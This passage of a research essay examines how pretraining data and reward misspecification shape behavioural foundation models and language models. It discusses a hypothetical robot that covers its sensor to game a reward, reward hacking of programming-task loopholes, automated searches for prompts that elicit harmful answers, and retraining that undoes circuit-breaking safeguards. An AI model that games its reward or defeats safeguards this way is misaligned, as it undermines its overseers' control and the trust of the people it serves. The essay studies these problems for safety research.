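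This is encouraging evidence that a well-chosen base distribution can compensate for an incomplete reward. But an incomplete reward is a milder problem than one that favours the wrong behaviour. The bonus for human-like states is only one term in a sum, so a policy can give up some of it to gain more of the requested reward. Human-like motion is also not necessarily safe, since people kick, push and fall. The simulated body doesn't perceive objects or other people, so the experiment could not show whether it would harm them.

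Tying the model to the recordings also removes some ability. FB-CPR scored 41 on a reward for doing a handstand, compared with 251 for TD3, and it generally does poorly on movements unlike those in the recordings. Yang's rule against flipping causes the same kind of loss.

Tirinzoni and colleagues also tested whether a large, diverse dataset would make the tie to human recordings unnecessary. They trained a forward-backward model offline, without the recordings, on all 30 million transitions that FB-CPR had generated during training. It did substantially worse than FB-CPR. The second model lacked both the recordings and the chance to practise, so the comparison can't separate their effects, but it shows that variety alone was not enough for competent behaviour.

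### Errors in inferring the task

Even a correct reward can produce the wrong behaviour if the model converts it into a poor task vector. Many of these models describe each state by a list of features $\phi(s)$ and choose the task vector $z$ that makes $\phi(s)^{\top}z$ match the reward as closely as possible on average. In *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026) stress that the resulting policy is near-optimal only for rewards that some combination of the features can express. They found that when a model learns its features by predicting future states, the features of different states gradually become more alike, which shrinks the range of rewards it can express. Adding a regularization term that keeps the features distinct mostly solved this problem, and the method still worked on data with poor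 coverage, where earlier methods did badly.

The model can rank covering the sensor first even when the owner supplies the *true* scores, which include a negative score for covering it. In this example, each of the four routines is a single state, and the model's only feature is how clean the room looks to the sensor (0.8, 0.5, 0 and 1, respectively). With the broad data, the best fit is $z=0.29$, which gives cleaning a reconstructed reward of 0.23 and covering the sensor 0.29.

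With the narrow data, the best fit is $z=1.22$, and the reconstructed rewards for the three recorded routines are all within 0.11 of the true ones, so a designer who checked the fit would find little wrong with it. But the same vector gives covering the sensor a reward of 1.22, more than it gives anything else. Only pessimism, or the robot's lack of practice at covering the sensor, would keep it from trying. With the broad data, the designer could at least see the error, because the reconstructed reward for covering the sensor is off by 0.79.

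Adding a second feature that marks a covered sensor fixes the problem for the broad data, since the fit can now give that feature a large negative weight. It doesn't help with the narrow data, where that feature is always zero, which means its weight could be anything. So when the reward is right, a behavioural foundation model benefits from bad behaviour in the sample it uses to infer the task.

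Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, describe this kind of misranking in general. Least-squares fitting minimises the average squared error, so the most common states dominate the fit, and a rare state with a high reward can end up below many states with low rewards. Let $\hat r$ be the reconstructed reward. They prove that

$$J(\pi_r;r)-J(\pi_{\hat r};r)\;\le\;\lVert M^{\pi_{\hat r}}-M^{\pi_r}\rVert_1\;\cdot\;\max_s|\hat r(s)-r(s)|$$

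where $\pi_r$ and $\pi_{\hat r}$ are the best policies for the two rewards. An inaccurate reconstruction does no harm if the policy still visits the same states as the best one. Their method, BLS, therefore starts from the least-squares vector and adjusts it to widen the gap between high-reward and low-reward states, without moving far from the original fit.

On nine navigation and manipulation tasks, BLS raised the average success rate for all five types of features Tu and colleagues tried, in the best case from 32.6 to 45.3 per cent. The improvement was largest where least squares failed badly. In one maze, least squares succeeded 74.3 per cent of the time with 50 features per state but only 9.2 per cent with 500, while BLS stayed at about 80 per cent or above. More features can thus make the inferred task much worse. With one type of features, BLS averaged 39.1 per cent, close to the 37.7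 per cent of a method that receives the goal directly rather than inferring a reward.

Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, look at a different fault. An inferred task vector can call up a policy that visits states the data hardly covers, where the model's value estimates are unreliable. They show that a trained forward-backward model already contains an estimate of how much more often each policy visits a state-action pair than the data does:

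$$w_z(s,a)\;=\;\frac{d^{\pi_z}(s,a)}{d^{D}(s,a)}\;\approx\;(1-\gamma)\,W_z^{\top}B(s,a)$$

Here $W_z$ is the average of $F$ over the starting situations, and $\gamma$ is the factor that reduces the weight of each later step. The method, ZOL, uses these ratios to estimate each policy's reward from recorded pairs alone, and searches for a better task vector near the original one. It also penalizes the average of $(w_z-1)^2$, which is the $\chi^2$ measure from *Correlated Proxies* with the dataset in place of the base policy.

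Asadulaev and colleagues report consistent gains, but in Tu and colleagues' comparison ZOL averaged 40.2 per cent and plain least squares 40.8. ZOL was far better on a task with several household objects (33.5 against 7.6 per cent) and clearly worse in three of the five mazes. Keeping closer to the data evidently helps on some tasks and hurts on others.

All these methods need a sample of states with rewards attached. When the reward is a person's reaction, no such sample exists in advance. Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, instead let the model find the task by trial and error. At each step it picks a task vector expected to yield either a high reward or a large reduction in uncertainty, acts on it, and updates its estimate from the reward it receives. They have tested this only in a nine-by-nine grid. Nothing in the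 rule would stop a household robot from covering its sensor to find out whether the owner minds, and a robot with a broader repertoire could try more such things.

### Where wrong rewards remain untested

Work on task inference aims to make a model follow the requested reward more faithfully. If that reward is the sensor reading, a more faithful model will cover the sensor more reliably. BLS, for example, would place the covered states in its high-reward group and then widen the gap between them and all other states. Tu and colleagues score every policy by the reward it was asked to maximise, so their results can't show this drawback.

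A test of misspecification has to give the agent one reward and score its policy by another. *Correlated Proxies* did this for agents trained online from a single base policy in each environment. Li and colleagues did it for offline learners, but their wrong rewards were crude and each had a separate training run. The nearest equivalent for behavioural foundation models comes from Tirinzoni and colleagues, whose human judges assessed how natural the movements looked, which the reward had left out. The judges did not assess safety, and every FB-CPR clip came from a model tied to human motion. Comparing such a model with an untied one, on rewards that favour a recognisably harmful movement, would show whether the tie protects against harmful movements as well as awkward ones.

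ZOL's penalty keeps the policy close to the data in the measure that *Correlated Proxies* recommends, but the theorem behind that recommendation assumes that the proxy correlates with the true reward over the data. In the opening example, the correlation was 0.99 for the narrow data and had vanished for the broad data. The penalty would therefore do least to improve safety with broad datasets, the kind that behavioural foundation models are meant to use.

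## Do language models show the same pattern?

Developers build large language models in much the same order as behavioural foundation models, starting with data and adding goals afterwards. In *pretraining*, a network learns to predict the next *token* (a word or part of one) in a very large collection of text, much of it from the web. The resulting *base model* continues a text roughly as similar texts in its training data continue. *Post-training* then turns the base model into an assistant, using example conversations, human preferences or rewards for correct answers.

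In reinforcement learning terms, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the base model is a policy that copies its data. Post-training steers that policy. Pretraining text contains much that post-training discourages, such as insults and dangerous instructions, and developers commonly filter some of it out before pretraining. Deciding whether to filter it is similar to deciding whether the cleaning robot's data should include rugs.

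### How far the comparison goes

The people who wrote a language model's training text had their own purposes and weren't trying to cover every kind of sentence. An insult on a forum, for example, may have done exactly what its author wanted. A text collection is therefore more like a pooled log of millions of policies, each following an unrecorded reward, than like exploration data.

Language models also don't need to learn the transition probabilities that Jin and colleagues' explorer had to estimate, because adding a given token to a text always produces the same longer text. However, every sequence of tokens produces a different text, so covering all policies is hopeless. A model therefore has to generalise from similar text to write sensibly.

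For the same reason, data support means less for language models. A language model gives every response a nonzero probability, including responses missing from its training data. Pessimistic methods therefore have no sharp boundary to enforce, and filtering can make a response less likely but cannot rule it out.

Broad text may have an advantage because it can include judgments of the behaviour it records. The robot's log shows only that a rug went down, whereas a web page may contain an insult, a reply explaining why it was cruel and a moderator's warning.

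### Adding toxic text to clean text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether pretraining on more toxic text makes a model easier to detoxify afterwards. (The first author is not the Li of the survival-instinct experiments.)

Their argument starts from how a network stores concepts. Roughly, each concept is a direction in the space of the network's internal activations. A network usually has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so some directions overlap. Li and colleagues measure the *entanglement* of concept $i$ by its largest overlap with any other concept:

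$$\mathcal{E}_i\;=\;\max_{j\neq i}\,|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

where each $v$ is a direction of length 1. Suppose toxicity has an overlap of 0.9 with talk about religion. Pushing the activations 10 units away from toxicity then also moves them 9 units along the direction for religion, and the model may get worse at discussing religion.

The researchers suspected that concepts rare in the data end up more entangled. To test this, they trained a tiny network with a four-dimensional internal state on sequences from three simple generators, which together produced twelve features. Twelve directions in four dimensions must have an average entanglement of at least 0.43. They varied how rare one generator was, with ten training runs for each setting. As that generator's share of the data grew, the entanglement of its features dropped sharply towards the average for the other generators' features, about 0.8.

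They then pretrained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on mixtures of C4, a filtered collection of web text, and posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum that served as a source of almost purely toxic text. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the share of 4chan from 0 to 25 per cent in steps of five percentage points, with two training runs at each level.

To see whether toxicity had become easier to detect inside the network, the researchers trained a *probe*, a simple linear classifier, on the activations of each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that pass information between positions in the text. Each probe predicted whether human annotators had labelled a passage toxic. The probes were on average only about one percentage point more accurate for the model trained with 25 per cent 4chan data than for the model trained with none. But more heads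 had highly accurate probes, which matters because the steering method uses only the heads with the best ones.

That method is *activation steering*, which shifts the activations of 30 selected heads away from the toxicity direction while the model writes. The model's weights don't change, and the operator chooses the size of the shift. Li and colleagues tried strengths of 4, 8 and 12. They had each model continue 3,000 prompts from each of two collections, ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts, and an automatic rater scored the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 100. They also measured how well the model still predicted ordinary web text. The table compares clean data with the 10 per cent mixture. Each cell gives the ToxiGen score, the Real Toxicity Prompts score and the prediction loss, and lower is better for all three.

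| Method | Clean data | 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 31.2 / 2.60 | 49.5 / 46.1 / 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 / 31.0 / 2.62 | 29.1 / 24.8 / 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 24.8 / 2.63 | 16.3 / 20.1 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 / 20.4 / 2.72 | 8.2 / 14.3 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 13.3 / 2.88 | 2.6 / 7.1 / 3.23 |
| Training on example conversations | 39.3 / 28.0 / 2.68 | 37.6 / 25.8 / 2.71 |
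| Preference training (DPO) | 38.9 / 29.7 / 2.71 | 27.5 / 13.0 / 2.73 |

Adding toxic text to the pretraining data made the base model more toxic, but with every steering method, the model trained on the mixed data was less toxic than the one trained without toxic text. Li and colleagues also compared their approach with two earlier methods, MEDA and INST, which label the pretraining text by toxicity and later ask for non-toxic text. These scored 22.0 and 19.0 on ToxiGen, and 28.3 and 30.1 on Real Toxicity Prompts. With weak steering, the mixed-data model beat both methods on both collections and had a lower loss.

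The benefit peaked at about 10 per cent toxic data. Beyond that, the steered models became more toxic again, though they stayed less toxic than the steered clean model. DPO showed a similar curve, with little difference between 10 and 15 per cent. The researchers don't recommend 10 per cent as a general rule and say developers would have to find the right share by experiment.

### How much the toxic data helped

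Comparing rows of the table overstates the benefit, because strong steering also damaged the mixed-data model more than the clean model. The mixed-data model's loss rose from 2.62 to 3.23, which is equivalent to going from a choice among 14 equally likely next tokens to a choice among 25. For the clean model, the increase was from 13 to 18. This fits poorly with the entanglement argument, which predicts that a more distinct direction causes less collateral damage.

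A fairer comparison holds the loss roughly equal. The mixed-data model with medium steering and the clean model with strong steering have similar losses (2.85 and 2.88). They score about the same on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.3 and 13.3), but the mixed-data model scores much lower on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8). The best evidence that toxic data helps comes from weak steering, which raised each model's loss by just 0.03 but lowered the mixed-data model's ToxiGen score by 33 points and the clean model's by only 5.

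Besides being more toxic than C4, 4chan text is informal, argumentative and full of slang. The experiment had no version with an equal amount of harmless forum text, so some of the improvement could come from a wider range of styles.

Li and colleagues also ran an automated search for prompts that elicit harmful answers. With strong steering, the search succeeded on 46 per cent of 200 test requests against the model trained on clean data and 38.5 per cent against the model trained on mixed data. This difference of 15 requests could be chance. Without steering, the search succeeded at least 80 per cent of the time against both models.

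General ability hardly changed with the share of toxic text. But all the models scored between 31 and 33 per cent on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge where guessing would give 25 per cent. Because these scores are so close to chance, they are weak evidence about how toxic text would affect a capable model.

### Removing knowledge before it is learned

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, took the opposite approach to a different kind of content. They wanted to keep a model from learning certain biology that has both legitimate and dangerous uses. They were concerned about open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Once such a model is public, its developer can't recall it or control how people use it.

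Their strict filter used a list of keywords to remove about 8 per cent of the documents in the main pretraining data. A milder version, used in the last stage of pretraining, passed flagged documents to a small classifier that could keep the harmless ones. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering.

In one of two test formats, the filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the removed subject. Their scores for general knowledge, reading and common sense were essentially unchanged. The questions about the removed subject tested factual knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, so they don't measure whether a model could help anyone do harm.

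The main comparison was with *circuit breaking*, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text. Circuit breaking initially worked about as well as filtering, but further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid it, whereas the filtered models' scores did not change. Filtering also withstood up to 10,000 steps of deliberate retraining on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the post-training safeguards did. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is still not much training in absolute terms.

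Filtering did not stop a model from using a passage supplied in its prompt. Circuit breaking did, and the two worked well together, but no defence in the study withstood retraining combined with supplied passages. The researchers also tried adding deliberately false documents about the subject, but this gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps by familiarising them with the topic.

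### A style and a body of facts

Li and colleagues' results seem to favour keeping bad text in the training data, while O'Brien and colleagues' seem to favour removing it. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that the results differ because toxicity is a tendency that needs no precise knowledge, whereas scientific facts are precise and come from a small part of the data. Li and colleagues' numbers support this. Their model trained without any 4chan posts still scored 41.4 on ToxiGen, against 49.5 for the model trained with them. Removing the posts left most of the toxic behaviour in place and made it harder to detect. Insults consist of common words, so a model can produce them without training on many, but it can't work out a laboratory finding from unrelated text.

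The studies also differ in who they assume controls the model. Activation steering requires the developer to apply it every time the model runs. Anyone else who has the weights can leave it out, and then the mixed-data model is the more toxic of the two. Filtering is meant for cases where an outsider has the weights and retrains them.

There is also some evidence on the other two combinations. When a trusted developer wants to suppress knowledge, filtering has less of an advantage, because circuit breaking worked about as well until someone retrained the model. Filtering may not help much either when an outsider wants to bring back a bad tendency. O'Brien and colleagues retested models that Maini and colleagues (2025) had trained on text filtered for harmful content, and found that they were not consistently harder to retrain than unfiltered ones. On this evidence, filtering has a clear advantage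 only when the content is precise knowledge and outsiders can also change the weights.

The case for keeping toxic text also relies on labels. The probes learned from passages that people had marked as toxic or not. Similarly, examples of harm in the control tasks helped learners that had a correct cost signal. If the annotators had overlooked some kind of abuse, the model would have learned to write it from the extra 4chan posts, but the developer would have had no direction to steer away from.

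### Stories about how AI systems behave

Pretraining text also describes AI systems, often as deceptive or power-seeking. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models trained on such descriptions come to match them. They pretrained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on ordinary text and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

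The test had 4,174 scenarios, each with a good and a bad option. The synthetic documents covered the situations in about two thirds of them. The rest came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they test whether the effect carries over to new situations. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which the base models chose the bad option.

| Pretraining text | Scenarios with matching documents | Other scenarios |
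|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| AI discussion removed | 31 | 22 |
| Bad examples added | 51 | 40 |
| Good examples added | 9 | 6 |

Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped far more, and doing both was little better than adding good examples alone. Tice and colleagues point out that in many of the good examples, the AI system considers the harmful option and rejects it. The added text therefore included harmful options together with a judgement on them, while the filtered text contained hardly any of either.

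All four models then went through the same post-training. When they were also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose badly 9 per cent of the time and the ordinary model 34 per cent. The model trained with bad examples also did better than the ordinary one, though worse than the one with good examples. Tice and colleagues suggest that this may be the effect Li and colleagues found with toxic text, where early exposure to a behaviour makes it easier to train away. But when the researchers added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, the harm could outlast post-training.

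With two options, guessing produces 50 per cent bad choices, so the scores of 45 and 51 are near what a model would get without understanding the scenarios. Choosing between two written options is also very different from acting. Each model had a single training run, and the safety examples in post-training dealt mostly with other risks, such as toxic language and requests for dangerous help. Post-training did not include reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which is now common at leading companies. The results therefore don't show whether the good examples would still influence behaviour under strong pressure from a reward.

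### Labelling text during pretraining

Instead of removing or adding text, a developer can label what is there. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain the reason with a simple formula. Suppose the training text comes from several kinds of source $f$, such as an encyclopedia and a forum. A base model has to infer from the preceding text which kind it is continuing, so its prediction is a weighted average:

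$$P(\text{next token})\;=\;\sum_f w_f\,P_f(\text{next token})$$

Here $P_f$ is the prediction for text of kind $f$, and the weight $w_f$ is how probable that kind seems after the preceding text, so whoever writes that text controls the weights. Suppose a model initially assigns a probability of 99 per cent to encyclopedia text and 1 per cent to forum text. A few sentences that are a thousand times more likely on a forum than in an encyclopedia raise the probability of forum text to 91 per cent. Broad pretraining text gives the model more kinds of text it can produce, and a user can elicit them with only a prompt.

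Castillo and colleagues therefore supply $f$ separately. They describe each stretch of text by which of 844 features it has and lacks, and a second network passes this description to the language model during pretraining. The language model can read the description but not alter it, so a user's text can't overwrite it. They report that their 3-billion-parameter model was easier to steer than comparable open models were with prompts or activation steering, and that it resisted attempts to steer it back.

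This is similar to relabelling in reward-free learning, except that the labels describe the text and are added before training. Like a task vector, the method doesn't commit the model to any particular values. If one of the features is abusive language, whoever controls the channel can ask for more of it as easily as less. The design protects the developer's goal from a user's text, but not against a mistake in the goal itself.

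Castillo and colleagues also cite AxBench, a comparison of steering methods in which shifting activations performed worse than simple prompting and further training. Li and colleagues found the opposite for toxicity, perhaps partly because toxicity is an unusually easy concept to locate.

### Does reward training remove behaviour?

In small environments, a task reward made discouraged actions rarer but did not erase them. If reward training did erase discouraged behaviour in language models, the pretraining text would matter much less. The closest evidence for language models comes from mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers.

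Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on such problems. They counted how many problems a model could solve in a single attempt and how many it could solve at least once in $k$ attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

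$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem in 1 per cent of attempts has about a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Large values of $k$ therefore show what a model can still do, even if rarely. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by one model with 7 billion parameters at different points in training.

| Training steps | Practice problems, 1 attempt | Practice problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
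|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Training made the model much more reliable but slightly reduced the range of problems it could solve at all. On 30 competition problems, the base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues conclude that training mostly makes existing solutions more frequent. Learning from a stronger model's written solutions, by contrast, expanded the range.

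The narrowing is less certain than the lack of expansion. The researchers compared six training algorithms, and models trained with three of them matched or slightly outperformed the base model on new problems with 256 attempts. In their test, a small penalty for distance from the starting model made the narrowing worse, although such a penalty might be expected to preserve variety.

The models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, and the researchers leave open whether much more training would change the result. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes the general conclusion, claiming that reinforcement learning can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model when training follows a curriculum.

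Even if Yue and colleagues are right, what disappeared in their experiments was rare *correct* solutions, which the reward favoured. They did not measure how far training removes behaviour that the reward discourages. The mathematics of the simplest case suggests that it fades slowly. Suppose a policy chooses among a few responses, with probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta_a}$, and training adjusts the numbers $\theta_a$ to raise the average reward $J$. The push on each number is

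$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta_a}\;=\;\pi(a)\,\big[r(a)-J\big]$$

Training pushes against a bad response in proportion to how often the policy still gives it. Suppose a bad response gets a reward of 0 and everything else gets 1. When the bad response makes up 10 per cent of responses, the push against it is 0.09. At 0.1 per cent, the push is only 0.001. Each halving of the bad response's probability therefore takes about twice as long as the one before, and the probability never reaches zero. In a real network, discouraging one insult probably makes similar insults less likely too, so a whole category could become rare faster than this. But training does not directly correct a response it never samples.

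Retraining experiments also suggest that the behaviour remains. Li and colleagues cite Lee and colleagues (2024), who showed that DPO bypasses the internal mechanism for toxic text instead of erasing it, and that a simple shift in the activations can restore the toxicity. Circuit breaking failed in a similar way after training on harmless articles.

### What the base model makes available

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, explain in theory why the base model matters so much. For a prompt $x$, let $\pi$ be a policy worth imitating and $\hat\pi$ the pretrained model. They define

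$$\mathrm{Cov}_N\;=\;\Pr_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right]$$

This is the share of the good policy's responses that it gives at least $N$ times as often as the model does. As with the earlier coverage ratio, smaller is better, but a missing response adds only its share of the good policy's output instead of making the measure infinite. If the model never gives a response that makes up 2 per cent of that output, $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ rises by 0.02.

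Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage in this sense is necessary and sufficient for best-of-$N$ selection to succeed. They also show that next-token prediction tends to produce it if the pretraining data contains good responses. In one of their experiments, coverage got worse while the model's overall fit to the data kept improving, so a better predictor is not always a better starting point for steering.

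The argument applies to any reward that marks responses as successes or failures, including a wrong one. Suppose a faulty grader accepts a harmful response that the base model gives once in 1,000 attempts. The response appears at least once in about 1 per cent of batches of ten samples, and in about 63 per cent of batches of 1,000. Since the grader scores it above any response it rejects, selecting from more samples makes the harmful response more likely to be chosen. If pretraining text made such responses more common, fewer samples would be needed to produce one. If the text also contained more correct responses, those would become easier to find too, and the theory alone doesn't determine which effect is larger.

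### Testing a wrong reward on language models

Nobody in the toxicity and filtering studies gave the model a wrong goal. Li and colleagues always steered the model away from toxicity, but reversing the sign of the steering direction would presumably push it towards toxicity. If toxic pretraining text makes the direction clearer, it should make steering more effective both away from toxicity and towards it.

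A direct test could start with models pretrained on their six levels of toxic text. Researchers would train each model with reinforcement learning against a flawed toxicity rater, such as one that penalises swearing but misses polite contempt, and have people judge the responses. If broad text mainly helps the model recognise toxicity, training against swearing should also reduce contempt, especially in the models trained on the most 4chan text. If broad text mainly gives the model more ways to exploit the rater's flaws, contempt should increase with the share of 4chan text. Another set of models, pretrained with harmless forum posts in place of 4chan, would help separate the effects of toxicity from those of informal style. The judges would need thousands of responses per model, because average behaviour and the range of possible behaviour can move in opposite directions, as Yue and colleagues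 found for correct solutions.

Reward hacking needs a separate test because it depends on both what a model knows and what it tends to do. A model learns to cheat on a programming task only if it produces a working trick and training then reinforces it. A trick that a model tries once in 10,000 attempts may take thousands of attempts to appear. If descriptions of the trick in earlier training data raise that rate to one in 100, it will probably appear within a few hundred. Filtering out such descriptions might therefore delay hacking, while including stories in which an AI system notices a trick and declines to use it might weaken the tendency to hack.

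Tice and colleagues note that pretraining text already includes technical writing about reward hacking, but they did not vary it separately. Their good examples also failed to prevent *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of unsafe examples makes a model misbehave much more broadly. A useful experiment would compare models pretrained on no text about reward hacking, on plain descriptions of it, and on the same descriptions with a refusal. Researchers would then train all three on programming tasks with a known loophole, and record how soon each began to exploit the loophole and whether it then misbehaved on unrelated tasks. Repeating this with models of several sizes would show whether findings from models with 1 to 7 billion parameters carry over to the far larger ones that companies deploy.
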